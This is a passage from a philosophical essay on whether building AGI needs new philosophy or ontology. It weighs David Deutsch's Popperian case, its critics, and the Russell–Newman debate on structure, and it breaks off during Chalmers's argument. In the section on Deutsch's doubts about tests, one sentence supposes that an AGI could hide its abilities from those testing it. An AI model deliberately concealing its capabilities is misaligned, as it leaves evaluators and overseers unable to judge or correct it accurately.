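# Does artificial general intelligence require new ontology and philosophy?

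## The two claims and what each would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the breadth and level of human intellectual ability. Most people who work towards it treat it as engineering. They design programs, train them on data and test the results. Some thinkers believe this cannot be enough, because philosophy or science still lacks ideas the designers would need.

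That belief rests on two claims. The requirement claim is that nobody can build AGI without new philosophical or ontological understanding. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, called philosophical progress a prerequisite for developing AGI. The structure claim is that science describes only how things relate and change, and that human thought or experience is something more. The philosopher Philip Goff argues for it in *Are electrons conscious?* (Oxford University Press, 2017). In his view, the sciences from neuroscience down to physics describe only what matter does, while experience is part of what matter is in itself.

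Structure, in this sense, is a pattern of relations that stays the same even when different things stand in those relations. A game of chess keeps its structure when bottle tops replace the pieces. A thing's intrinsic nature is what it is apart from its relations and effects.

Neither claim obviously implies the other. Goff's essay is about brains and electrons, and he draws no conclusion in it about what machines can do. Deutsch wants new philosophy because he thinks programmers do not yet know what to program. He also thinks that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical process, given enough time and memory (the universality of computation), so he is not looking for something that programs cannot capture. Anyone who offers the structure claim as a reason for the requirement claim therefore needs a further argument to connect them.

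### Experience, content and causal role

The structure claim covers thought as well as experience, and these raise separate problems. Phenomenal experience is what it is like to undergo a mental state. A cook who bites into a chilli detects a chemical, reaches for the milk and warns the guests. The cook also feels the burn. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, holds that specifying a mechanism that does the detecting, reaching and warning is enough to explain them. He argues that it is a further question why any feeling accompanies them, and that a complete account of the mechanism might not answer it.

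The content of a thought or symbol is what it is about, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. When a diner orders a hamburger, the word "hamburger" is about a kind of food. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions about a Chinese story by matching symbols according to an English rulebook. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the story mentions restaurants or hamburgers.

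Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is, whatever plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as its example. When someone stubs a toe, the injury causes an inner state that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong, the wish for it to stop, and a wince. Functionalists count any state with this causal role as pain. Nerve fibres might play the role in people and silicon in a machine.

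A causal role is a piece of structure. A functionalist about every mental state must therefore reject the second half of the structure claim, because on that view a description that gets all the roles right leaves out nothing mental. Someone may also be a functionalist about belief and memory but still think that the burn of the chilli is something more, or may worry only about content. Anyone arguing from the structure claim has to specify whether they mean experience or content, because a missing feeling and a missing meaning would not obviously have the same consequences for what a machine can do.

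### AGI as performance and AGI as a mind

Researchers who want to measure progress define AGI by performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving a system and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, and reporting what share of the adults the system beats on each faculty. The list covers what a system accomplishes and leaves open how. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) test whether an AI can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.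 Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. That score identifies a specific failure, but it doesn't show whether fixing it would take new philosophy or just a better memory system.

Performance definitions of AGI differ on which performance counts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also quotes a definition based on learning, under which an AGI efficiently picks up new skills and solves problems for which nobody designed or trained it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, so a single system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. None of the definitions depends on whether the system has an inner life. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the Levels of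 AGI framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, explicitly allows for an AGI that shows no characteristics of consciousness while it does its tasks.

Other writers define the goal as a machine that has a mind. Searle used the term strong AI for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other cognitive states. He contrasted it with weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, to which he had no objection. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, observe that people often conflate strong AI with AGI because they take consciousness to be either a precondition of general intelligence or a result of it. Deutsch's definition does not fit neatly into either kind. He says that AGIs are people, which sounds like a claim about minds, but his test for being a person is the ability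 to create new explanations.

Whether AGI requires new philosophy can depend on how AGI is defined. Suppose that engineers, using no new philosophical ideas, build a machine that equals educated adults at every intellectual task and feels nothing. The machine would refute the claim that AGI requires new philosophy if AGI is defined by performance, but not if the definition demands experience, however capable the machine became. Under the second definition, no test score could refute the claim, but it would be a claim about minds that need have no practical consequence.

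A middle position judges a machine by how it produces its answers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defended it in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which reported a *Nature* commentary arguing that current systems already have general intelligence. He pointed out that a big enough look-up table could, in principle, return a suitable reply to anything a person might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The usual rejoinder is that such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant to what the word "intelligence" means, and he may well be right. But size does matter to the requirement claim, which concerns what people can actually build.

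### Three meanings of "ontology"

In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist. Chalmers uses the word this way when he distinguishes theories of consciousness that keep the existing physical ontology from those that would expand or reconceive it. If AGI requires a new ontology in this sense, then the world contains some kind of thing or property that present science omits, and designers must take it into account to build AGI.

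AI researchers also use "ontology" for the categories in which a machine represents its surroundings. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) treats an agent's ontology as the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. The agent may replace that model with a better one, and a goal stated in terms of the old model may then have no clear meaning. These categories can change without any change in the world, as when a child stops counting whales as fish. "A system's categories" is a better phrase for this meaning. If AGI requires new categories in this sense, the machine must be able to form concepts that nobody supplied, and engineers might achieve that without discovering any new kind of thing.

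In much of computer science, an ontology is a vocabulary that engineers write for some subject, together with rules for how its terms relate. A hospital's ontology might include rules that every patient is a person and that every prescription has exactly one prescriber. Software can then check records against these rules. Someone who says that AI needs better ontologies in this sense is asking for more or better vocabularies and rules.

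Confusing these meanings makes bad arguments look good. If hand-written vocabularies prove too brittle for everyday life, that is a reason to let machines learn their categories, but it is not evidence that physics has overlooked part of reality. Conversely, a proof that experience is a basic feature of the world would not settle whether a machine could learn to tell whales from fish.

### What the new understanding would be for

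People want a theory of general intelligence for at least four purposes: to build a generally intelligent system, to explain why it works, to recognise one when it arrives, and to know whether it has experience. The requirement claim is about building one.

People can make something without knowing how it works. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast does. Natural selection produced the brain without any theory, and Deutsch himself writes that nobody is close to knowing what brains do to achieve their abilities. So general intelligence can come into existence without anybody understanding it. This does not show that engineers could build it without understanding it, since evolution had an enormous number of organisms to work with and hundreds of millions of years.

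Recognising AGI requires an agreed definition and good tests, and both are in short supply. Burnell and colleagues complain that no clear framework exists for measuring progress towards AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions by how well they could settle disputes, finds that the Levels of AGI framework sets out requirements for future benchmarks but doesn't supply a battery of tests that anyone could run. This lack also affects how AGI is built, because engineers use tests to guide their work and a bad test can mislead them. But it is still a measurement problem, which better psychology might solve without changing anyone's view of what exists.

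*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that even extraordinary competence in behaviour settles surprisingly little about phenomenal consciousness. If so, a machine could do everything a person does, and good tests of its ability would still not tell its makers whether it felt anything. The case for new philosophy looks strongest on this question, but accepting it here does not automatically mean that building artificial general intelligence requires new philosophy too.

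AGI requires something if every route to AGI fails without it, and something is helpful if it makes some route shorter. Examples of philosophers giving AI researchers useful ideas, however many there are, show that philosophy helps, not that AGI requires it. A single AGI built without the supposed requirement would show that it isn't required. Even if new philosophy is necessary, it may not be sufficient. Deutsch says that clearing away philosophical errors will not by itself supply the design.

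The line between a philosophical advance and an engineering idea is harder to draw. Roughly, a philosophical advance changes what people take knowledge, thought or existence to be, while an engineering idea changes only how they build a machine. Deutsch thinks it plausible that a single idea separates us from AGI. Suppose that idea turned out to be a training method that worked before anyone could explain why. A defender of the requirement claim might then call the method philosophy, but if that were allowed, no machine could ever count against the claim. To avoid this, defenders have to say in advance which understanding is missing and hold that it must come before the machine. Deutsch does so, naming Karl Popper's theory of how knowledge grows.

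### The capability premise

With the terms fixed, and with AGI defined by performance, the route from the structure claim to the requirement claim runs as follows.

1. Science describes only structure.
2. Human thought or experience is something more than structure.
3. So a complete scientific description of a person leaves something out.
4. Whatever science leaves out makes a difference to what a machine can do.
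5. So a machine without it will fall short of human ability somewhere.
6. Engineers cannot give a machine the missing thing unless they first understand it.
7. So nobody can build AGI until someone gains that understanding.

The structure claim supplies only the first two steps and what follows from them. Without step 4, the capability premise, the argument ends at step 3, which identifies a gap in the scientific description of people but implies nothing about what machines can do. A machine that had all the structure and nothing else might then write, plan, invent and argue as well as anyone. If AGI is defined as having a mind, the argument doesn't need the capability premise, because a machine without the missing thing would not qualify, whatever its abilities. The conclusion would then be about making minds and would set no limit on performance.

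Some of the best-known arguments for the structure claim are in tension with the capability premise. Chalmers asks his readers to conceive of a zombie, a being physically and behaviourally identical to a conscious person but with no experience. He thinks that zombies probably cannot exist in the actual world, but he takes their conceivability as evidence that experience is something beyond the physical. Searle likewise stipulates that the man with the rulebook gives perfect answers. Both thought experiments are designed to isolate the missing ingredient, experience or understanding, so its absence makes no difference to behaviour in them. The capability premise therefore needs evidence of its own, though these cases do not refute it, because experience or understanding might help produce behaviour in real brains that the thought experiments attribute to something else.

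Recent papers on machine consciousness disagree about how closely experience and ability are linked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that capacities such as spatial orientation, or keeping track of what other people believe, can in principle exist without consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that rich experience and flexible general intelligence may require the same organisation, but cautions that the match may come from choosing markers of consciousness that were already sensitive to intelligence. Even without this caveat, the suggestion would do little to support the capability premise. If the right organisation brings both experience and intelligence, then what matters for ability is structure, which science can describe.

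Step 6 is easy to miss, and Goff's own position gives a reason to doubt it. He favours panpsychism, the view that all matter involves some form of experience. If he is right, the matter in a computer chip already has an experiential intrinsic nature, whether or not the chip's designers have a theory of it. Goff concedes that nobody has explained how tiny experiences could combine into one large one, so the chip as a whole might still lack a mind. But an appeal to intrinsic nature does not alone show that engineers must understand it before they can use it.

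A defender of the capability premise has to name an ability that people have and show why no arrangement of causal roles could produce it. The universality of computation makes this difficult. If a computer can emulate every physical process in a brain, it can also reproduce the signals that the brain sends to the hands and mouth. The defender must then hold either that something non-physical alters those signals or that some of the brain's physics cannot be emulated. Deutsch, the best-known advocate of the requirement claim, accepts neither, so he cannot use the capability premise to support that claim.

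## The argument that philosophy must come first

Deutsch made his full case in 2012, in the *Aeon* essay that the Oxford Martin School abridged. He wanted to explain how AGI could be possible yet, in his view, no closer than it was in the 1950s. His argument has five steps.

1. Brains are physical, so by the universality of computation a computer could emulate one, and some program would be an AGI.
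2. In sixty years of trying, nobody has made any progress towards writing it.
3. The program must be able to create explanatory knowledge, which is Deutsch's term for understanding why and how something is so, as opposed to predicting that it will be.
4. Nobody can specify this ability by saying which outputs should follow which inputs, as programmers do for other software.
5. So programmers first need a theory of how minds create explanations, and finding it is a job for philosophy.

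### Universality and the sixty years

Universality began as a guess by Alan Turing and others. Deutsch says that he proved it in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, calls it the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle and describes a problem about it as important, open and neglected. The proof is only as secure as the physics it starts from, and Roger Penrose thinks that brains exploit physics that no computer can simulate. But Deutsch hardly needs the proof here. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a Conscious Entities blog post on his essay, points out that if brains can produce general intelligence, it seems natural that a machine could too. Most of his critics agree. However, this step establishes only that a program for general intelligence exists, not how to write it.

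The claim of sixty years of failure is more contentious. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, one reader objected that probabilistic graphical models were a very important advance. These models let a program represent how the likelihood of one event depends on others. Deutsch would not count them as progress toward AGI. In a talk recorded as Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that as a program an AI is the opposite of an AGI. If no success in AI can count as progress toward AGI, the record of failure is guaranteed and cannot be evidence that anything is missing. Otherwise, the claim describes the field in 2012 and needs to be checked again against every system built since.

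### What a programmer can specify

Programmers usually know what a program should do before they know how it will do it. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit must turn 0 into 32 and 100 into 212, and any method that gives the right answers will do. Deutsch argues that we can't list the right answers in advance for a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that physicists infer from the way galaxies move. Anyone who wrote down the acceptable explanations would already have thought of them, so the program would produce nothing new.

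We may still be able to test for answers that we can't list in advance. A codebreaker doesn't know what an intercepted message contains, but can recognise plain German, and so can program a computer to search for the key that produces it. A LessWrong reader made the same reply about dark matter, arguing that a program could propose hypotheses, work out their consequences and compare them with existing data, all inside the computer.

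Deutsch's answer to this is that a good explanation must fit the data and also be hard to vary, so that changing its details would spoil it. *Book Review*, an online essay on Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, gives the example of a hypothesis that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but nobody should bother, because nothing in it explains why the dose is one kilogram and not two. A program that checked only for fit would produce endless theories like this. To weed them out, it would have to judge explanations, and Deutsch thinks that a judge needs the same ability as the thing it judges. He makes this point about the Turing test, in which a person converses with a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human. He argues that programmers cannot automate the person's part without already knowing how to write an AGI.

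Another LessWrong reader observed, however, that even a weak signal about which candidates are doing better can guide a search. For instance, a program might count how many details of a theory it could change without making the predictions worse. This would be a crude and perhaps bad measure of what Deutsch means, but he hasn't proved that every such measure must fail.

He also argues more directly that thinking is not a relation between inputs and outputs. A brain in a vat, temporarily cut off from every nerve that carries signals in or out, would go on thinking and may hit on a new explanation, although it has no inputs or outputs. This is convincing against anyone who defines thought as behaviour, but it should worry an engineer less. A car parked in a garage still has a top speed, which its makers chose and then tested on a track. Similarly, the brain could explain its new idea once someone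 reconnected it, and builders can aim for that ability and test for it.

### Conjecture, criticism and updating

Deutsch takes his view of explanation from Karl Popper, who rejected induction, the supposed process by which people derive general laws from repeated observations. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) uses Popper's best-known example. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan disproves it. On Popper's account, people start with a conjecture, which may come from anywhere, then criticise and test it, and a conjecture that survives is still tentative.

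Deutsch's example is the calendar. He had seen years beginning with 19 on thousands of days, but he was not surprised when they began with 20, as someone who merely expected the future to repeat the past would have been. LessWrong readers replied that this makes induction look stupid by giving it too little data, since a learner that had seen all the dates from 1900 to 1999, or had learned how counting works, would find 2000 quite plausible. Another reader pointed out that the learner has to come up with the hypothesis that the years are counting upwards, and that more data is not enough, because looking at the calendar every second instead of every day would not help.

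Many people who think about AI describe learning as Bayesian updating. A learner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as data arrive:

new probability of a hypothesis = (its old probability × the probability it gave to the data) ÷ (the sum of these products for all the hypotheses)

Deutsch (2019) objects in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that updating can only fine-tune or choose among the guesses a learner already has, and cannot generate new ones.

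For example, suppose someone watches a machine that reports heads or tails, and considers three equally likely hypotheses: that it tosses a fair coin, that its coin lands heads three times in four, and that its coin lands heads one time in four. The machine actually alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. If the coin were fair, the first eight results would have a probability of (1/2)⁸, or 256 in 65,536. Under each biased hypothesis, they would have a probability of (3/4)⁴ × (1/4)⁴, or 81 in 65,536. Because the three hypotheses started out equally likely, the observer now gives the fair coin a probability of 256 / (256 + 81 + 81), or 61.2%, and updates the probabilities in the same way after each further result.

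| Results seen | Fair coin | Heads three times in four | Heads one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 61.2% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 89.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 40 | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The observer does the arithmetic correctly and still becomes almost certain of something false. Alternation was never on the list of hypotheses, so its probability started at zero, and no amount of updating could raise it. A starting probability of just one in a thousand would have risen above 99.9% after twenty results. Updating can quickly make an unlikely but true hypothesis probable, but the hypothesis has to come from something other than updating.

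One remedy, which a LessWrong reader credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is to set aside some probability for "other hypotheses". The observer could then suspect that the list was wrong. But this catch-all makes no definite prediction, so the formula alone can't determine how fast its probability should grow, and it doesn't indicate what the missing hypothesis is.

A better reply is to let a machine supply the hypotheses. In Solomonoff induction, which several LessWrong readers raised against Deutsch, the hypotheses are all the programs that could have produced the data. In the simplest version, a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. If the program for "alternate, starting with heads" took ten bits, it would start with a weight of 1 in 1,024, close to the one in a thousand above, without anyone having to think of it. Deutsch is right that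 updating does not create hypotheses, but that doesn't show that a machine can't create them.

The ideal procedure requires an enormous amount of computation, since there are about 10³⁰ strings of just a hundred bits. No computer can carry it out exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will ever finish, so programmers have to use limited versions. One LessWrong reader compared testing every possible program to writing a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. When another reader said that creativity is just search, someone replied that this was like saying dark matter is just physics.

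In 2019 Deutsch himself called the quest for understanding a search, in the broadest sense, through a space of ideas far too large to exhaust. He and his LessWrong critics disagree about how to make that search efficient. Deutsch thinks that people must first work out a theory of conjecture and criticism. His critics expected ordinary engineering to be enough, with programs that learn from earlier problems where to look. Updating needs a supply of hypotheses, but this does not favour either side.

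His defenders can still argue that a good theory is more than a probable one. *The worldview of David Deutsch* sets out the argument. If a theory has probability q, its negation must have probability 1 − q. Explanatory value is not split between them in this way, because merely denying a good theory explains nothing. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they explain a great deal. This is a good reason not to build an artificial scientist that judges theories only by their probability, but it leaves open whether a program could score theories by what they explain.

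Popper's more radical claim was that another white swan does not even make it more probable that all swans are white. A review of *The Beginning of Infinity* in Physics Today called it deeply problematic to deny that evidence can raise a theory's probability. Velthoven and Marcus defend Popper's claim with an argument they take from a podcast. "All swans are white" is equivalent to "all non-white things are not swans", so if a white swan supports the first statement, a red pen supports the second, and a red pen would then be evidence about swans. Bayesians usually answer that a red pen is such evidence, but that there are so many non-white things in the world that the support is too small to notice. Deutsch's argument about AGI doesn't depend on Popper's radical claim, because even if evidence does raise probabilities, someone or something still has to think of the hypotheses.

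### A program without an objective

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch also attacks the usual way of building AI, in which programmers define a testable objective and train a program to meet it. In chess, his example, there are far too many possible continuations to examine, so every improvement since Turing's 1948 design has come from further narrowing the program's search to lines likely to end in checkmate or at least a draw. An AGI could have the thoughts that this narrowing excludes. It might give up a winning line for a more interesting one, invent a new game or refuse to play. Its objectives would be ideas like any others, which it would create and revise itself. Nobody could state in advance what would count as a successful output, so Deutsch concludes that programmers will have to abandon testable objectives.

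Deutsch is suspicious of tests in general. In his account of prehistory, people were able to create explanations for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed any departure from custom. Someone who watched them for a lifetime might have concluded that they could only imitate. An AGI could also hide its abilities. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test for a future model, Deutsch replied that people show their general intelligence through their own history of choosing what matters to them.

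Deutsch may be right that a finished AGI would have no fixed objective, but a process with a fixed objective might still produce such an AGI. Schools set exams, and some pupils who pass them later have ideas that no examiner foresaw. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, yet it produced humans, some of whom take vows of celibacy.

Deutsch comes close to admitting that programmers could build an AGI without a theory of how minds create explanations. He asks whether they could instead evolve one from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual environment. If they succeeded, he writes, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering. He adds that nobody knows how to keep the population from settling into a static culture, which is a real reason to doubt that the method would work. But he does not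 say that it would fail, and his moral objection does not show that it would.

### Goertzel's reply

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, answered the *Aeon* essay the same year in *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet*. He agreed that AGI is possible and differs from single-purpose AI, but he thought the delay had nothing to do with Popper. He blamed weak computers, low spending on AGI compared with systems built for one task, and what he called the integration bottleneck. He thought a mind needs many complex components that work together, and that the behaviour of the whole depends sensitively on each of them. A team might therefore build a decent memory, planner and language system and still fail to combine them into anything intelligent.

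Velthoven and Marcus quote Deutsch's remark that expecting an AGI without first understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if people build them tall enough. Goertzel responded to Deutsch's call for a theory first by pointing out that a painter can make a beautiful picture without a theory of beauty.

Which comparison fits better depends on whether builders can tell that they are getting closer to AGI. A painter can see that the sky is too heavy and repaint it, but adding floors to a skyscraper brings it no nearer to flight and gives its builders no hint of what to try instead. Deutsch's doubts about tests are therefore essential to his case, since without them an AGI project would look much more like painting. His arguments show that tests can mislead, but not that builders would get no useful guidance from them.

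Goertzel's reply leaves universality intact and depends on it, since better hardware would not help if no computer could do the job. He also gives no reason to doubt that an AGI must be able to explain things, or that nobody can list new explanations in advance. The argument from the record of failure is weaker. Even if there had been no progress by 2012, weak computers and thin funding could explain that, so it does not point to a gap in philosophy. The conclusion that a theory must come first is the weakest step, because nothing in the earlier steps excludes success by trial and error. Goertzel's own diagnosis could also be wrong. It is unsurprising that he saw integration as the bottleneck, since he had long worked on systems that combine many methods, but his being wrong would not make Deutsch right about philosophy.

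The two also disagree about how much is missing. Deutsch thinks a single idea may be enough. He reasons that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A LessWrong reader pointed out a flaw in this argument. If general intelligence takes four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them, the genetic difference would be small, but an engineer starting from scratch would need all four. A few changes in DNA might also simply make the brain grow for longer, in which case the difference would be one of size and would involve no new idea.

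### Two later versions

Velthoven and Marcus apply Deutsch's case to the AI of 2024, including language models and image generators. They describe a program that learns to distinguish cats from dogs using labelled photographs. If most of the dogs were sitting on grass, the program may treat a green background as a sign of a dog, as though it had inferred a false general law from particular cases. Similarly, if all the positive cases in a medical dataset came from academic hospitals, which have the most advanced scanners, a program might link the scanner with the disease. They argue that generative models learn to produce samples that resemble their training data, whereas Einstein's theory of gravity contained elements completely unlike Newton's. They conclude that AI works by induction, that it cannot create new explanations, and that progress in philosophy is a key requirement for AGI.

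The photograph and scanner examples show that programs pick up accidental correlations. People do too, and researchers can often catch the error by testing on pictures of dogs indoors or on scans from another hospital. The larger conclusion is hard to reconcile with Popper's own philosophy. Popper argued that observations cannot establish a general law, but he did not restrict where a proposed law may come from. Velthoven and Marcus themselves report that he would accept a guess or a hunch, so it is hard to see why he would exclude a suggestion from a trained network. Velthoven and Marcus could answer that a network does not criticise what it suggests, but they would then have to show that no amount of training could teach it to, and the example of the cats and dogs is not evidence either way.

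They also make their claim very hard to refute. They write that even if an AI prints a literal explanation, it serves as one only after the human user recognises it as an explanation. By this rule, a machine could never show through its output that it creates explanations, because the reader would always get the credit. The rule changes what an AGI would have to be but doesn't explain how to build one. To argue that new philosophy is needed, they rely on Deutsch's point that nobody knows how people form and criticise explanations. That is a gap in our understanding of people, and the builders of an AGI may or may not have to fill it.

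In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) criticize researchers for measuring intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do. They openly redefine the goal, proposing an "ontology of intelligence" with three conditions. A system must generate new categories, as a child does on learning that water keeps its volume when poured from a short cup into a tall one. It must coordinate its ideas by giving reasons, as a pupil does when explaining why an answer is correct. And it must sustain its identity over time, so that it can explain what it used to think and why it changed its mind. Without these, they hold, a system may simulate intelligent performance but does not yet qualify as an existing intelligence. A system that met all three conditions might be a "Second Being" alongside humanity.

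Despite the title, the paper does not claim that the world contains a kind of thing science has missed. By "being", Wang and Ji mean a set of conditions, some of which they describe as testable, and not a mystical essence. They consider the objection that a system which always gives correct answers might not need reasons or a continuous identity. They answer that its correctness would be accidental and that calling it intelligent would empty the word of meaning. They may be right about the word "intelligence", but they concede that such a system could exist, and it would count as AGI under a definition based on performance.

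The conditions are more useful when read as a list of abilities. Wang and Ji argue that language models recombine old patterns, contradict themselves when pressed and cannot explain why they changed position. These are claims about performance, and they may be true of one model but not the next. The demand that a system create categories out of nothing is probably too strong, since Kepler, one of their own examples, took the ellipse from Greek geometry. The other demands, such as lasting memory and consistent reasons, are goals engineers already recognize. A team could adopt them as an ordinary specification without accepting any of the accompanying philosophy.

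## The argument that science describes only structure

Deutsch thinks present physics is good enough for AGI and that the missing philosophy concerns knowledge. According to the structure claim, there is something physics itself cannot describe. The modern form of this claim goes back to two British books of the 1920s. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that physics describes how events are related and the equations that govern their changes, but not their intrinsic nature. The astronomer Arthur Eddington defended a similar view a year later in *The Nature of the Physical World*.

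Russell started from perception. He assumed that when someone hears two notes of different pitch, two different stimuli have reached the ear, and that the stimuli for a whole scale must form a series that matches the order of the notes. The listener can work out that order but not what the stimuli are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) compared this kind of knowledge to what a blind man can learn about a picture from a description.

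### What mass and charge do

Mass is a good example because it seems solid. A physicist can compare the masses of two trolleys by giving them the same push. If one picks up speed half as fast as the other, it has twice the mass. Mass is a measure of how much a thing resists acceleration, and force is whatever accelerates things that have mass. Stubenberg (2016), in *Notes to Neutral Monism*, quotes Chalmers as saying that physics specifies the role of mass but not which property plays that role.

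With charge the point is even clearer. The force between two charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r is

F = k × q₁ × q₂ ÷ r²

where k is a constant, a positive result means that the charges repel each other, and a negative one means that they attract. Charges of +2 and +3 give a product of 6, and so do charges of −2 and −3. If every charge in the universe changed its sign, this law would give exactly the same forces as before. Nothing in it depends on what being positive amounts to, apart from the pushes and pulls between positive things and other things.

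The structure claim allows physics to describe some intrinsic properties, such as shape, as long as those properties ultimately consist of relations. Shape looks like an exception because a ball's roundness seems to belong to the ball alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* gives a reply that goes back to Leibniz. A ball is round because every point on its surface is the same distance from its centre, so its roundness consists of relations among its parts.

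Eddington thought everyone knows of one real exception. He described the data of physics as "pointer readings", the numbers scientists take from dials and scales. Instruments could take such readings from his own brain, and there he knew what lay behind them because he was conscious. He suggested that whatever lies behind the readings of other matter is of a similar nature, though not always conscious in the full sense. This suggestion explains why an argument about electrons became an argument about minds, but it draws a very broad conclusion from a single case, and brains are unusual objects.

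### Newman's objection

The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman found a flaw in the idea that we know *only* structure. By his definition, two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of the first system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the relation of the second. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line joining each pair who know each other.

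Suppose physicists discover three hidden things and can find out only that some relation links them in a chain. The relation holds between the first and the second and between the second and the third, but in no other case. As a set of ordered pairs, it is {(1, 2), (2, 3)}.

Any three objects also form a chain under some relation. For a teapot, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower, one such relation is the set {(teapot, Moon), (Moon, Eiffel Tower)}. This set counts as a relation because Russell defines a relation as the class of pairs for which it holds. Three objects yield nine ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself, and a relation may include or omit each pair, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible relations. Six of these are chains, one for each order of the objects. The physicists' claim that *some* relation links the hidden things in a chain would therefore be true of any three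 things, so they have discovered only that there are three hidden things.

The same trick works in general. Let D be a set of things with a relation R, and let A be any other set with the same number of members. Choose a one-to-one pairing f that takes each member of D to a member of A, and define a new relation S on A:

S = {(f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) is in R}

Then A has exactly the structure under S that D has under R. We can carry over every relation in a theory this way, however many there are and however complicated they are. Newman concluded that if we know only the structure of the external world, we can discover only how many things it contains.

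A scientific theory also has to fit observations. Modern versions of the objection allow for this by keeping the words for observable things and replacing each theoretical term with "there is something that ...". Physicists would then claim that there is something that leaves a certain track in a detector, without calling it an electron. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) argues that even this is a form of anti-realism. Such a theory is true if it fits the observations and there are enough unobserved things, so it makes hardly any claim about what the unobserved things do.

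The usual fix is to restrict which relations count. Newman tried several restrictions, including accepting only "real" relations, meaning those with some property besides holding between the particular things they link. He imagined four events, one of which is linked to each of the other three. If we name them *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, then the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links the first event to each of the others. This relation counts as real because it is more than a list of pairs, but it is obviously not what physicists are looking for. Newman also thought it would not help to accept only "important" relations, because nobody can compare the importance of relations if they know only which things those relations link.

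Newman thought the only workable repair was to admit that we know some relation directly. His candidate was causal proximity, roughly the relation between events that happen next to each other in space and time. With this repair, a claim about structure can be false. For example, it would be false to say that the teapot, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower form a chain in which each thing is next to the following one. But anyone who understands causal proximity knows something that isn't purely structural, and he pointed out that critics will then ask why we can't know other such things directly too.

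Russell replied in a letter in April 1928, which most readers have taken as a concession, but Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text. Whatever Russell meant, the force of the objection depends on what the structural claim is. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes the claim that some relations or other fit the pattern, which depends only on how many things there are, from the claim that the world's actual relations fit it, which is far from trivial. Suppose a coded message reports that "glim" links Ann to Bob and Bob to Cat, and that "glim" stands for one particular relation. A reader who can't decode the word still learns something, since that relation might have linked them differently. But something beyond structure has to make "glim" stand for that relation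 rather than one of the other 511 possible among the three.

A weaker form of the structure claim survives, in which science describes causal, spatial and temporal relations rather than bare patterns. This form also rules out the invented relations that Hilary Putnam later relied on when he claimed that a rock performs every computation. Some philosophers think Newman's result shows that matter must have an intrinsic nature. The result does show that we know, or at least refer to, more than pure structure, but the addition might just be causation.

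### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers builds causation, space and time into the argument from the start. He uses "structure" to mean arrangement in space and time and in the more abstract mathematical spaces of physics, and "dynamics" to mean how this arrangement changes. His argument has three premises.

1. Physical accounts describe the world in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. However far anyone reasons from such an account, the conclusions will also concern only structure and dynamics.
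3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.

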